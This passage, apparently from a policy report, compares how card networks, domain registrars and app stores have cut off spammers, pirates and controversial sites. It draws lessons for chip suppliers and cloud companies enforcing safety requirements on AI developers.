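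Stopping the sellers altogether was harder. Across all accounts, 21% had no further successful order after a complaint and 18% had none without one, which is practically no difference. Pharmacies were slightly less likely to stop after a complaint. For software, the share was 38% after a complaint and 18% without one, but the 38% is only 6 of 16 accounts. If complaints had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about one time in nine.

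Other evidence suggests that the effect on software sellers was real. Researchers had joined the programs as affiliates and read the operators' announcements. In late November 2011, one program, OEMPay, told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-speaking underground forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era", using the trade's name for counterfeit software. A week later, a report on the forum said that all the programs had closed. Four banks had handled most of the software payments before the campaign, and afterwards the sellers spread across eleven new ones.

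Part of that scattering had a different cause, a Baltic banking crisis in the same month involving one of the four banks, Latvijas Krajbanka.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the campaign's success to its persistence. The software company complained about all the programs and then about each new account they opened. Any bank that took on one of these sellers could expect a complaint almost at once, so even banks that specialised in risky merchants had no reason to want them as clients. The complaints against pharmacies were less consistent, and the pharmacies had more money and more experience at evading them. A program called PharmCash lost accounts at two banks after complaints in November 2011, opened new ones at the same two banks, lost those as well, and moved to two banks in China.

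The probability of a cut-off, *d* in the customer's inequality, therefore has to include the chance that the next supplier also refuses. A single refusal mostly led a seller to switch providers, but the software sellers seem to have given up because they expected the next bank to drop them too.

The samples have weaknesses besides their size. All the test orders used Visa cards, and the researchers placed few orders between April and August 2011. They had details of only some complaints, so the comparison group may include accounts that had drawn complaints. Sellers had learned to recognise test buyers and may have deliberately refused some of their orders.

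### How the sellers evaded the rules

McCoy and colleagues recorded several ways in which sellers kept taking money. Each has a rough counterpart in the supply of AI chips.

| What the sellers did | Details in *Priceless* | Closest counterpart in chip supply |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a false merchant category | Pharmacies posed as cosmetics shops or grocers | A buyer misstates what the chips are for, or a cloud tenant disguises a training run as inference |
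| Laundered payments through another merchant | An online wallet company and a Spanish car rental agency served as cover | A front company buys or rents chips for a barred customer |
| Screened out test buyers | Sellers phoned customers, asked for identity documents and blocked suspicious cards | A reseller deals only with buyers it knows, or a neocloud prepares one clean site for inspectors |
| Dropped the complaining brand's goods | Two software programs kept their accounts by removing one company's products | A developer moves only the disputed work to chips from a supplier that doesn't enforce the rule |
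| Used other payment methods | Western Union, bank transfer, cash on delivery, PayPal and Bitcoin | A developer switches to Huawei chips, to TPUs or to older chips |

In 2010 about a tenth of the pharmacy transactions had the wrong category code. After Visa's new rules singled out the pharmacy codes as high-risk, nearly half the transactions over eight months were miscoded, and close to 70% were in the last two months of the study. The rules had made correct coding more burdensome. A chip supplier that attached heavy checks to training runs above a certain size would give customers the same reason to split up or relabel their runs.

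Evading the cutoffs by laundering payments through an unrelated business broke the rules outright, so anyone could report it, and many banks closed the account as soon as they learned of it. Screening out test buyers was another form of evasion, but it also put off real buyers. When a program called RxPayouts began asking new customers for photo identification, one of its spammers complained that only about 10% of orders were still going through. A neocloud that grew suspicious of unknown customers would also lose business, though less, since companies that rent thousands of chips expect to identify themselves.

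Two programs selling counterfeit software kept their accounts at a pair of German banks by removing the complaining company's products from their shops. Only a brand's owner could complain about counterfeits of it, and the other software companies hadn't organised to do so. Some pharmaceutical programs similarly replaced Viagra with generic versions. A similar gap would open for chips if Nvidia enforced a safety requirement and Google did not, because a developer could run a job that broke the requirement on Google's TPUs without losing its Nvidia supply.

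Sellers of counterfeit software tried switching to PayPal and Bitcoin, mostly without success, because shoppers wanted to pay by card and could easily buy from a rival site that took cards. An AI developer that switches chips doesn't have this problem, because its own engineers do the work and its users may never notice.

### Cutting off domain names

A registry runs a web address ending, such as .com or .cn, and registrars sell addresses on its behalf. For generic endings like .com, a body called ICANN sets the rules and accredits the registrars. As in the card system, ICANN reaches the final customer through an intermediary, and it can punish a registrar by withdrawing its accreditation.

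*On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention*, by Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, studied two attempts to use control over domain names against spammers. China's registry made the first. In 2007 and 2008 it had sold .cn addresses for one yuan, about 15 US cents, and spammers bought them in bulk. On 14 December 2009 it began to require paper documents from buyers, and the lowest price rose to 69 yuan, about $10. Spammers stopped registering .cn addresses almost immediately. By mid-January they were registering Russian .ru addresses as fast as they had registered .cn ones, and the volume of spam had not changed.

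Spammers had a stock of .cn addresses, which they went on using for about six weeks. Chips pose the same problem on a larger scale, because buyers can keep using the ones they already have after a supplier cuts them off.

The second attempt was more selective. In September 2010 the American registrar eNom, which had been criticized for ignoring complaints, agreed to act on lists of illegal pharmacies from a verification company called LegitScript. Liu and colleagues checked 14,286 .com addresses known to have led to online pharmacies. eNom had sold 1,223 of them and put 825 of those (67%) on hold, which stopped the addresses from working. One program moved 100 of its addresses to another registrar within three days in October, presumably to save them.

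However, eNom had sold only 9% of the pharmacy addresses, so its holds removed only about 6% of the sample. Including the holds, about 72% of eNom's addresses dropped out of the .com directory before their registration expired, compared with 47% of those at other registrars. The agreement might explain this difference of about 25 percentage points, but eNom's customers may also have differed in other ways.

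eNom also acted late, placing most of the holds on 22 December, weeks after the addresses had appeared in spam. Liu and colleagues cite a study of one large spam operation in which the average address was in use for less than six days. They concluded that action by a single registrar or registry is likely to be ineffective, and that ICANN would have to impose stricter registration rules worldwide.

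### Newer measurements of domain abuse

Since 5 April 2024, ICANN has required registrars and registries to act promptly to stop or disrupt phishing, malware and similar abuse when they have actionable evidence of it. The change did not make registration stricter. The DNS Research Federation tracked about 10,000 reports of phishing and malware a day from September 2024 to May 2025. The share of reported addresses that a registrar or registry had disabled within 24 hours rose from 13% to 20%, and the share disabled within seven days rose from 20% to 55%.

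The response became faster, but it was still slow compared with the attacks. Most phishing and malware attacks last no more than 24 hours, according to the Federation, and some last only two. The Federation also measures response time only from when an address reaches a blocklist, a shared list of addresses known to be harmful. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) found that domains criminals had registered for phishing went undetected for a median of 16.3 days.

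The NetBeacon Institute, which also measures domain abuse, reports much higher rates of action, between 80% and 90% a month. The Federation attributes most of the difference to method. NetBeacon allows 30 days, counts each domain once in that time, and seems to include action by web hosting companies. The Federation looks only at registrars and registries, and counts a domain again for each day someone reports it. Neither set of figures isolates the effect of the new rules, and the Federation's begin five months after the rules took effect. *ICANN's anti-abuse measures look to be having the desired effect*, published by the Dutch registry SIDN, concluded after a year that registrars were handling reports better but left open whether the measures were working.

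ICANN has rarely used its formal penalties. It opened 463 investigations under the new rules between April 2024 and early December 2025 and issued four formal notices of breach, according to its *Contractual Compliance Update* (2026). The small number of notices doesn't necessarily mean that enforcement failed, because most cases ended without one. By April 2026 ICANN had opened nearly 530 investigations and resolved more than 480, which helped to disable over 25,000 abusive domains, according to *ICANN Reports Two Years of DNS Abuse Enforcement* (2026), a summary of ICANN's figures by the registrar NiceNIC.

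NiceNIC is an odd source for this summary, because the consulting firm Interisle found that 88% of the domains registered there in 2025 ended up on blocklists (Domain Name Wire, *What percentage of new domain registrations are for malicious purposes*, 2026). NiceNIC still described itself as accredited by ICANN when it published the summary.

ICANN sometimes terminates a registrar's accreditation. CADE Project's *ICANN terminates two registrars over compliance and DNS abuse failures* (2026) reports that the Estonian registrar Trustname.com was to lose its accreditation on 11 September 2026, after receiving four notices in three months and repeatedly failing to deal with phishing reports.

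ICANN's investigations directly reach only a tiny share of blocklisted domains. *Malicious Actors Accounted for as much as 20%* (Aaron, Strutt and Rose, 2026), Interisle's summary of its findings, reports that 8.5 million of the nearly 85 million new generic domains in 2025 were on blocklists by mid-May 2026. The 25,000 domains from two years of investigations equal about 0.3% of the 8.5 million from that single year. Registrars also disable many domains without an investigation, so this percentage measures ICANN's direct reach, not the full effect of its rules.

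Making domains harder to get seems to matter more than removing them quickly. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) examined about 28,000 domains that criminals registered for phishing through 157 registrars between August 2023 and January 2024. It compared registrars and address endings on 73 features, including prices, identity checks and speed of removal. Each dollar off the price was associated with 49% more malicious domains, and free extras such as web hosting with 88% more. Registrars that let customers automate domain registration or account creation had 401% more. Strict limits on who could register were associated with 63% fewer. Removal speed made little difference, probably because a phishing site can steal enough passwords in a few hours to pay for itself.

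These are correlations, and the finding about speed has another weakness. To exclude hacked legitimate sites, the researchers kept only domains disabled within a month. Registrars that never act therefore hardly appear in the data, so the result compares fast removal with fairly fast removal. CircleID's *What the Interisle report reveals and what it does not* also points out that the study ties abuse more strongly to discounts than to the basic price.

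Registration restrictions probably deter lawful buyers as well as criminals. In a second comparison, between malicious and ordinary domains, restrictions made a domain only about 19% less likely to be malicious. If restrictions had kept out only criminals, the drop would have been much closer to 63%. The two models use different samples, so the contrast is only suggestive. But some restrictions limit a domain ending to one region or profession, which is bound to exclude many honest customers.

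These results favour having chip suppliers apply access conditions before delivery over trying to catch misuse afterwards. A criminal gets most of the value of a phishing site on its first day. Similarly, a developer that trains a dangerous model has what it wants once the training run ends, so cutting off its chip supply a month later would only punish it.

ICANN's members are debating a rule closer to the software company's method. Registrars currently have to investigate only the domain named in a complaint. A proposal at ICANN's June 2026 meeting would make them investigate every other domain the same customer registered, according to Webhosting.today's *ICANN meets June 8* (2026). Any binding rule would take much longer to adopt.

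### How far the results carry over to AI chips

Losing a bank hurt spammers more than losing a domain, largely because banks were harder to replace. Spammers replaced a domain in minutes and carried on as before. Replacing a bank took weeks and large sums of money, and some software sellers closed. A chip supplier's threat is worth taking seriously for the same reason. An AI developer that lost Nvidia would have to rewrite its software and compete for scarce TPUs, which would take far longer than opening a bank account.

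The payment studies are better evidence about cloud companies than about chip designers, because banks can close card accounts and cloud companies can end a customer's access, while delivered chips keep working. Chip designers could copy the practice of holding back card revenue by requiring a deposit from developers, which would leave them something to withhold after the final delivery. The deposit would have to exceed the cost of complying divided by the chance that a developer who didn't comply would lose it. If testing cost $50 million and a developer who skipped it had a one-in-two chance of losing its deposit, the supplier would have to hold more than $100 million.

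Test purchases worked because the offence was public. Anyone could visit the shop, order a counterfeit program and trace the bank. An inspector could test access conditions in a similar way, for example by trying to rent chips from a neocloud under a barred identity. Breaches of a rule against releasing models without a safety certificate would also be visible, because the model would be on sale without one. Test purchases would not reveal a secret training run, or a model that a company used only internally.

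The campaign against counterfeit software also depended on a company that had reason to keep complaining because it was losing sales. The company had the right to complain and could check each new account for the price of a copy of its own product. Nobody has a comparable stake in whether an AI developer runs its safety tests. A public agency could take on the role, but it would need a budget and the persistence to follow up every case.

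Banks lost little by dropping the spammers. Each program paid high fees but was a small customer with a bad reputation, and the State Bank of Mauritius or Azerigazbank could do without it. The largest AI developers, by contrast, are their suppliers' most valuable customers. None of these studies covered a supplier refusing a customer that important, so they do not show whether Nvidia or Microsoft would do it. The payment studies also did not count lawful merchants who lost their accounts by mistake, a problem that has caused long disputes in the card industry.

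How effective enforcement needs to be also depends on the harm it targets. Each phishing site that a registrar blocks spares some victims, so a rule that prevents 63% of malicious registrations does a great deal of good. The same holds for safety requirements that target common, limited harms, such as dangerous medical advice from chatbots. But if the aim is to stop every developer from building a model that could help cause a catastrophe, a single customer that gets past the supplier's checks could do most of the damage.

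## Case histories of card networks and domain registrars

The sellers of fake pills and pirated software in the spam studies were plainly breaking the law, and few outsiders minded when a bank dropped them. Card networks and registrars have also cut off poker sites, a publisher of leaked documents, a neo-Nazi website and the makers of legal video games. In those cases people disputed, sometimes for years, whether the companies should have acted at all.

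### Online gambling after 2006

The Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act became US law in October 2006. It barred gambling businesses from accepting card or bank payments for bets that federal or state law already prohibited. It also required the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules making payment companies block such payments. Companies had to comply fully from June 2010.

Blocking was simple because one merchant category code covers gambling, and a bank can refuse every payment with that code. The act protected a bank from lawsuits if it blocked a lawful payment that it reasonably believed was an illegal bet, so banks risked little by blocking too much. After New Jersey licensed online casinos in 2013, many banks kept refusing card payments to them.

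PartyGaming, a London-listed poker company, closed its American business as soon as the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act became law in 2006. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed. In April 2011, federal prosecutors charged the heads of both companies and seized the sites' domain names. They alleged that the companies had disguised players' deposits as payments to invented online shops selling goods such as jewellery and golf balls. After banks detected this, the prosecutors said, the companies persuaded a few small, struggling banks to process the payments knowingly in return for investment. PokerStars settled in 2012 for $731 million without admitting wrongdoing.

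A federal appeals court upheld the act in 2009 after a gambling trade association challenged it as too vague. Even with a statute and a court ruling behind it, the payment block drove out only the company that had shareholders to protect. That company's rivals worked around the block for more than four years, until prosecutors brought criminal charges.

Plaintiffs are still trying to hold payment companies responsible for gambling. According to *Payment processors targeted in Florida gambling lawsuit* (Lucy, 2026), five payment companies became defendants in August 2026 in a Florida casino case that could set a precedent for prediction markets.

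### Operation Choke Point

In 2013 the Justice Department tried to reach fraudulent merchants through their banks, using a 1989 statute that allows civil penalties for fraud affecting a bank. It sent subpoenas to more than 50 banks and payment processors. Many of the merchants it was looking at were online payday lenders. Bank examiners also had a list of about 30 "high-risk" types of business that the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, had published in 2011. The list included both Ponzi schemes and lawful trades such as ammunition sales, coin dealing and pornography.

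Banks responded by closing accounts, including those of lenders that said they had broken no law. The lenders sued the bank regulators in 2014, and members of Congress supported them. The FDIC withdrew its list that July, and in 2015 it told examiners to make any recommendation that a bank close an account in writing. The Justice Department confirmed in 2017 that the operation was over, and the lenders and the FDIC settled in 2019.

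The department's internal ethics office concluded in 2015 that its lawyers had not improperly targeted lawful lenders. That may well be right, but a merchant dropped by its bank could not tell whether an official had asked the bank to close its account. FIRE, an American free-speech group, quotes Greg Baer of the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for big banks, as saying that such decisions sometimes come from "a bank regulator whispering to them".

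"Operation Chokepoint 2.0", a 2025 report by Republican staff on the House Financial Services Committee, made the same complaint about the Biden administration's treatment of cryptocurrency firms. Jonathan Gould, who heads the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, endorsed the report in the OCC's *Comptroller Issues Statement on Congressional Debanking Report* (2025).

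### WikiLeaks and Backpage

WikiLeaks began publishing secret American diplomatic cables in November 2010. Senator Joe Lieberman publicly urged companies to stop serving it, and within days PayPal, Mastercard and Visa suspended donations to it without a court order. Kelly's *WikiLeaks Claims a TKO Over Visa in Iceland* recounts that the card networks said WikiLeaks was "engaging in or facilitating" illegal activity, although nobody had charged it with a crime. Computerworld reported WikiLeaks' own estimate that payments to it fell by 95%.

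DataCell, an Icelandic hosting company, agreed in October 2010 to run a payment gateway for WikiLeaks. Valitor, the Icelandic partner of Visa and Mastercard, closed the gateway without notice on 8 July 2011, when donations had only begun to arrive, according to *Wikileaks collectors' request denied* (Daðason, 2015). WikiLeaks also accepted bitcoin from 2011, and from July 2012 a French non-profit fund took donations for it through Carte Bleue, the French card system.

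Here the target could appeal, because DataCell could sue Valitor for breach of contract. In July 2012 a Reykjavik court ordered Valitor to reopen the gateway. Iceland's Supreme Court agreed in April 2013, calling the refusal "baseless" and setting a penalty of 800,000 kronur ($6,800) for each day of delay, as American Banker's *Iceland's Top Court Orders Valitor to Process WikiLeaks Payments* reported. In April 2019, almost eight years after Valitor closed the gateway, a district court ordered it to pay 1.2 billion kronur in damages, according to npinvestor.dk's *Based on the conclusion of the District Court in a case against* (2019).

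However, the ruling applied only to Valitor. Kelly quotes The Guardian's observation that even if Valitor resumed service, it might have no payments to process, because the money had to cross Visa's and Mastercard's networks first.

In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop dealing with Backpage, an American classified advertising site that he blamed for sex trafficking. Both did so within days. Backpage sued, and a federal appeals court held that the sheriff had violated the First Amendment by using the threat of prosecution to coerce the card companies. The ruling applied only to the sheriff and did not require Visa or Mastercard to serve Backpage again. Federal authorities shut the site down in 2018 and brought criminal charges.

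### Pornhub and the adult-content rules

Activists campaigned against Pornhub for much of 2020. On 4 December the New York Times columnist Nicholas Kristof reported that the site hosted videos of child sexual abuse, and he asked why card companies still served it. Visa and Mastercard investigated under their own rules against illegal content and cut the site off on 10 December, without an order from any court or regulator.

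Within days, Pornhub barred unverified users from uploading and removed most of its videos. It stayed online, with advertising as its main income. FIRE notes that during a later lawsuit against Pornhub's owner, MindGeek, Visa and Mastercard also stopped customers from using their cards to buy advertising on MindGeek's sites. Neither Pornhub nor the people whose lawful videos it had removed could appeal to an independent body.

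Mastercard then extended the demand to the whole industry. In April 2021 it announced registration, monitoring and reporting requirements for acquiring banks that serve adult sites, which took effect that October, according to a complaint filed against them by the ACLU (2023), a civil liberties organisation. According to FIRE, the sites must verify the age and identity of everyone shown and of whoever uploads the material, and review all of it before publication.

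These rules are the card industry's closest parallel to a rule against releasing an AI model before testing it. The supplier requires customers to complete a check before they publish, and the customers' banks must make sure they do. The supplier never looks at the videos itself. That design has worked well enough to last five years, though the networks wrote it alone. *Controlling the keys to the Golden City* (2026), a study based on 16 expert interviews and fieldwork at three industry conferences, concludes that Visa's and Mastercard's rules go beyond what the law requires and that the networks are not accountable to the people who work under them.

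Pressure from financial companies can also produce restrictions that nobody had specifically demanded in public. In 2021 the subscription site OnlyFans announced a ban on sexually explicit content, citing its banking partners, then reversed it within days after a backlash.

### Video games in 2025

Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexualisation of girls, objected in early 2025 to *No Mercy*, a game it described as a rape simulation. In July it said it had found hundreds of similar games on Steam, the largest shop for PC games, and on itch.io, a smaller shop for independent developers. It asked PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and Discover to "demonstrate corporate social responsibility" and stop processing payments for them (Reason, 2025).

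On 15 July Steam banned "certain kinds of adult content" and removed games, and on 23 July itch.io hid all its adult games from search, according to 404 Media. Many of the games were legal in the United States. Valve, which owns Steam, told PC Gamer that its payment processors had cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7. The rule, quoted in PC Gamer's *Mastercard deflects blame for NSFW games being taken down*, forbids transactions that are illegal or that may damage Mastercard's goodwill "in the sole discretion of the Corporation". The rule covers material that Mastercard considers patently offensive and without serious artistic value, and anything else it finds unacceptable.

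Mastercard's *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025) denied responsibility, stating that the company had not evaluated any game and that it allows all lawful purchases. That could be literally true even if Mastercard influenced the decision. By Valve's account, Mastercard spoke to the processors and their banks, the processors spoke to Valve, and Mastercard did not respond to Valve's request to talk directly. Valve therefore could not appeal to anyone who would admit to having made the decision.

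Steam and itch.io responded differently because Steam knew more about what it was selling. Steam approves each page before it appears, so it could remove particular games. In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), itch.io explained that anyone can publish there, that it had more than 2 million pages and that it could not trust the labels its users had chosen. It therefore hid all adult content without warning the creators, then began a review. It admitted that a company its size had little ability to "push back". It suspended Stripe payments for adult content, looked for other processors and restored free adult games to search about a week later.

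A cloud company facing a similar demand from a chip supplier might also react too broadly if it couldn't tell one tenant's work from another's. Payment companies have already made demands on an AI business. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* names Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, among the services they have recently pressed. People had used some of its models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The article calls that content actively harmful, although it objects to the campaign against games.

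### The order against "debanking"

By 2025 many American conservatives believed that banks refused customers for political reasons, a practice known as debanking. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the term also covers refusing people who work in lawful but politically unpopular industries. In August 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing banking regulators to investigate and stop debanking.

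*Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) reports that the OCC examined nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of documents in its review of the nine largest national banks. The OCC's October 2026 report includes cases on both sides of politics. PNC declined a credit line to a media company in 2021 after employees objected to the owners' conservative views. Capital One turned away groups that supported abortion rights, as well as a gun rights organisation. JPMorgan Chase repeatedly refused a conservative retailer, and employees later altered records to remove references to its politics.

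According to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026), all nine banks had policies that may have led to such refusals, and some of those policies were not public. But the OCC could not say how common the refusals were. Brown notes that some of its cases did not establish that politics caused the denial. One anti-immigration group, for example, withdrew its application for a pandemic loan because it didn't qualify.

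Gould, a Trump appointee carrying out a Trump order, called the evidence "irrefutable", which is stronger than his agency's own caveats allow. The banks also have reason to slant their accounts. JPMorgan Chase said years of regulatory scrutiny had made the industry too cautious, which shifts some of the blame to the government but also fits what happened in Operation Choke Point.

In March 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, wrote to the heads of PayPal, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard to warn that refusing customers over political or religious views might break the law against unfair or deceptive practices. *FTC Issues "Debanking" Warning Letters to Payment Industry* (Phillips, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a meaningful expansion of the campaign against debanking, which had until then centred on bank regulators.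 Ferguson also told Mastercard not to tolerate unlawful debanking by members of its network. PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games?* points out that this describes the Steam case rather well, but that the letters contain no promises to game makers.

Six months later the FTC penalised the payment processor Nuvei for failing to cut customers off. It alleged that Nuvei had processed over $30 million for Reimage, a technical support scam, even though Nuvei's own underwriters had called Reimage "very bad". The two policies are consistent in principle, since a processor can drop swindlers and keep people with unpopular opinions. But a bank often has only a suspicion to go on, and the OCC has warned that banks may use fraud rules as a pretext for refusing customers for political reasons. A chip supplier that enforced safety requirements could likewise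 be attacked both for the customers it refused and for those it kept.

### Pharmacies, police requests and seized domains

Domain registrars have faced similar disputes, beginning with pharmacies. When eNom put illegal pharmacies' domains on hold at LegitScript's request, it relied on its customer contract, backed by drug laws that the sellers were clearly breaking. The holds had little overall effect.

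Some registrars have refused requests to suspend sites. In October 2013 the City of London Police asked registrars to suspend several music download sites. One registrar complied, then blocked the owners from moving their domains to easyDNS, a Canadian registrar that wanted a court order before suspending a site. easyDNS took the matter to arbitration under ICANN's transfer rules, which required a court order before a registrar could refuse a transfer, and won in January 2014 on that basis. easyDNS later made an exception to its court-order policy for online pharmacies, after learning that a person had died from drugs bought through a domain it managed.

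Courts offer a stronger basis, but their orders have also gone wrong. From June 2010, American customs officials, often acting on complaints from film studios and record companies, used warrants to seize the addresses of sites accused of piracy or selling counterfeits. Judges signed these warrants after hearing only the government's side, and the warrants worked on any .com address in the world because Verisign, the registry for .com, is an American company.

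In November 2010 US officials seized the domain of Dajaz1, a hip-hop blog whose owner said that people in the music industry had sent him the songs. They returned it in December 2011 without filing charges. In February 2011 an operation against child abuse images seized a shared domain, mooo.com, which took about 84,000 unrelated sites offline for a few days. Rojadirecta, a Spanish site linking to sports broadcasts, lost its American domains, although Spanish courts had found it lawful. It kept operating under other domain endings and recovered the seized domains in August 2012, when the government dropped the case.

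Appeals can be much faster when a domain's owner and outside groups get a hearing. In February 2008 the Swiss bank Julius Baer persuaded a federal judge in California to order a registrar to disable wikileaks.org. News organisations and civil liberties groups protested, and the judge lifted the order within two weeks.

### The Daily Stormer

The neo-Nazi site the Daily Stormer lost its domain name in August 2017, after it mocked Heather Heyer, whom a far-right extremist had killed at a rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. Members of the public asked the registrar GoDaddy to drop the site. GoDaddy gave it 24 hours to leave, saying it had broken a contract term against inciting violence. The site moved to Google's registrar, which cancelled the registration within hours. Cloudflare, which protects websites against attacks, dropped the site two days later.

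The content was almost certainly legal in the United States, no official had ordered any of this, and the site had no right of appeal. It moved to the Tor network, which hides a server's location, and tried addresses under Russian, Albanian and many other endings. Registrars and registries dropped most of them in turn, but the site kept finding new ones and never disappeared for good.

Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told his staff that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided someone shouldn't be allowed on the internet. He added, "No one should have that power." Cloudflare had used that power without a written rule telling other customers what to expect.

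### Pirate libraries

Sites that share books and papers without permission have drawn much firmer legal action. The Dutch publisher Elsevier won an injunction against the scientific paper site Sci-Hub in an American court in 2015, and the American Chemical Society won another in 2017. Registries and registrars disabled several of the site's addresses. Its founder, Alexandra Elbakyan, who lives outside American jurisdiction, did not contest the cases and opened new addresses. In August 2025 the Delhi High Court ordered internet providers in India to block Sci-Hub. Providers are a different chokepoint from registrars, and they can keep blocking the site when it changes addresses, as long as the order is updated to cover the new ones.

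In November 2022 American authorities seized more than 200 domains belonging to Z-Library, a large collection of pirated books, and Argentina arrested two Russians whom the United States accused of running it. The site stayed available over Tor. In February 2023 it returned to the ordinary web and gave each user a personal domain, so that no single seizure would cut everyone off. Further seizures did not shut it down.

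Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirate libraries, announced in December 2025 that it had copied much of Spotify's music catalogue. Spotify and the record companies sued in federal court in New York, and in January 2026 the registry for .org disabled the site's main address, but the site continued at other addresses. In all these cases the owners could have defended themselves in court, but they mostly chose to stay hidden, and a new address cost them a few dollars.

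### Rules that no legislature passed

*Revenue Chokepoints* (2017), by the criminologist Natasha Tusikov, is the best-known critical account of how payment companies acquired this role. It examines an American programme for ending payment services to sites that sell counterfeit goods, and similar programmes for online advertising in the United States and Britain. The companies joined through agreements that are not legally binding. Tusikov argues that these agreements put into effect disputed parts of the Stop Online Piracy Act, a bill that Congress dropped in January 2012 after mass protests. The bill would have made payment companies stop serving sites accused of infringement.

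Her objection is partly about authority, because companies exercised something close to a power that a legislature had considered and the public had fought. She also objects that firms that may decide for themselves what is "inappropriate" can cut off lawful sites, by accident or on purpose. With few providers, a site that loses its payment service may not find another.

Brand owners and payment companies made their American agreement in June 2011, months before the bill reached the House of Representatives, so they could not have designed it to get around the bill's defeat. However, an earlier bill with similar payment provisions had already stalled in 2010, and the agreement continued to operate after Congress dropped the later one. The dates do not affect Tusikov's larger point that no elected body approved the rules and that a merchant could not easily find out what they were.

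The case for private cut-offs is that they can stop offenders whom courts can't. *Joint Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson and Commissioner Mark R. Meador* (2026), written for the Nuvei case, cites at least $10 billion in yearly American losses to Southeast Asian scam networks alone. The FTC's lawsuits do little to deter scammers thousands of miles away who already break many criminal laws, but a payment processor within the FTC's reach can stop them by refusing to connect them to American cards.

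Card networks can also act faster than courts. Visa and Mastercard acted on Pornhub in six days, while a lawsuit over each video would have taken months, and the victims would have had to find the uploader first. People whose images appeared on the site had tried for years to get them removed.

Ferguson and Meador argue against making payment processors liable for every bad merchant, because that would force them to turn away new and small businesses. They think the FTC should have to show that the processor knew of the fraud, should have known, or avoided finding out. A chip supplier could reasonably ask for the same standard, which in Kraakman's terms also limits the harm to innocent customers.

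The payment may still not be enough to change a profit-seeking company's behaviour. Nuvei agreed to pay $4.85 million. At the 10% rate that high-risk merchants often pay, its fees on $30 million would have been $3 million. A company facing the same payment would expect to lose money on the scam only if it thought its chance of getting caught was above about 62%. The settlement also restricts which merchants Nuvei may serve, which probably hurts the company more than the payment.

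### Why some cut-offs held and others leaked

| Target | Authority for the cut-off | What the target could use instead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker sites | Statute | Disguised payments through willing banks | Leaked until the 2011 prosecutions |
| Payday lenders | Bank-fraud law and informal pressure | Other banks | The government backed down |
| WikiLeaks | Network rules | Bitcoin, a French card system | Leaked; an Icelandic court reversed part of it |
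| Pornhub | Network rules against illegal content | Advertising, minor payment methods | Held; the site changed its practices |
| Steam and itch.io | Network rule on brand damage | Almost nothing for ordinary buyers | Held, with partial restoration on itch.io |
| Illegal pharmacies | Registrar contracts, with clear illegality | Hundreds of other registrars | Leaked |
| Daily Stormer | Registrar contracts | Other registrars, Tor | Disrupted but leaked |
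| Pirate libraries | Court orders | Other address endings, Tor | Leaked |

A legal basis does not explain which cut-offs held. Pirate libraries survived court orders, while Steam gave in to a vague contract clause. The law does seem, however, to determine whether a cut-off survives a challenge. The Icelandic courts found no valid ground for refusing WikiLeaks' donations, and Operation Choke Point collapsed when officials had to defend it in public. Even a clear violation does not guarantee success, since the pharmacies were plainly illegal and moved elsewhere. A clear violation mainly makes other suppliers willing to refuse the same customer, as with the banks that stopped taking counterfeit software sellers in 2011.

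The number of alternatives predicts the results better. A domain name is cheap and easy to replace, while shoppers can pay by card through only a few networks. But WikiLeaks and the poker sites also depended on cards, and unlike Pornhub and Steam, they held out.

Part of the reason, I suspect most of it, is what the companies demanded.

Pornhub and Steam could keep their business by giving up part of their content. WikiLeaks, the poker sites and the pirate libraries could comply only by closing or leaving, so they put their effort into evasion. An AI developer required to run safety tests can, like Pornhub, comply and stay in business. But a supplier should expect a Chinese company barred from having the chips at all to try evasion, as the pirate libraries did.

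Mistakes also do more harm when customers have few alternative suppliers. The Daily Stormer found many replacement registrars, which weakened the sanction, but the same availability would have protected a blameless site that a registrar dropped in error. A developer that Nvidia refused by mistake would lack that protection, so it would need a quick appeal more than a registrar's customer does.

These few disputes became famous because someone powerful or stubborn fought back. Ordinary refusals hardly ever come to light. According to FIRE, PayPal's then chief executive, Dan Schulman, said the company removed 10 to 100 accounts a month for promoting hate, violence or racial intolerance, and had never reversed one of those decisions. That is 120 to 1,200 a year, from one company under one rule. The famous cases make private enforcement look worse than it is if most of these removals were justified,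 but better if many were errors, because customers who lost without publicity don't appear in the record.

Causes are also hard to separate within a single case. Pornhub faced lawsuits, bad publicity and threats of legislation in the same weeks as the card ban, and the poker sites might have lasted much longer if prosecutors had not charged their owners. Steam is the largest business in the table to give way, but adult games were a small part of its sales, so the case does not show what Valve would have done if the processors had objected to its best-selling games.

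## Case histories of app stores

Apple makes the iPhone, approves the apps that may run on it, and can withdraw its approval later. This gives it much more direct control than card networks, which reach merchants only through banks, or domain registrars, which can take away a website's address but not the website. An app store is therefore a closer comparison for a chip supplier, especially if the supplier builds a hardware-enabled mechanism into its chips. App review also happens before release, as mandatory testing of AI models would.

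Google has looser control. It writes Android, the operating system that Samsung and many other companies put on their phones, and it runs the Play store. But Android users can also install apps from elsewhere.

### How Apple controls what runs on a phone

Apple's checks start before the developer has an app to sell. Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS* describes most of the steps:

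1. The developer registers with Apple, which verifies the real identity of the person or company and issues a certificate, a digital credential that ties software to its developer.
2. The developer signs the app with the certificate, so that the phone can detect any later tampering.
3. The developer submits the app to the store, where automated tools and human reviewers check it against Apple's guidelines. Updates go through the same review.
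4. The phone checks the signature and refuses to run code that lacks a valid one.
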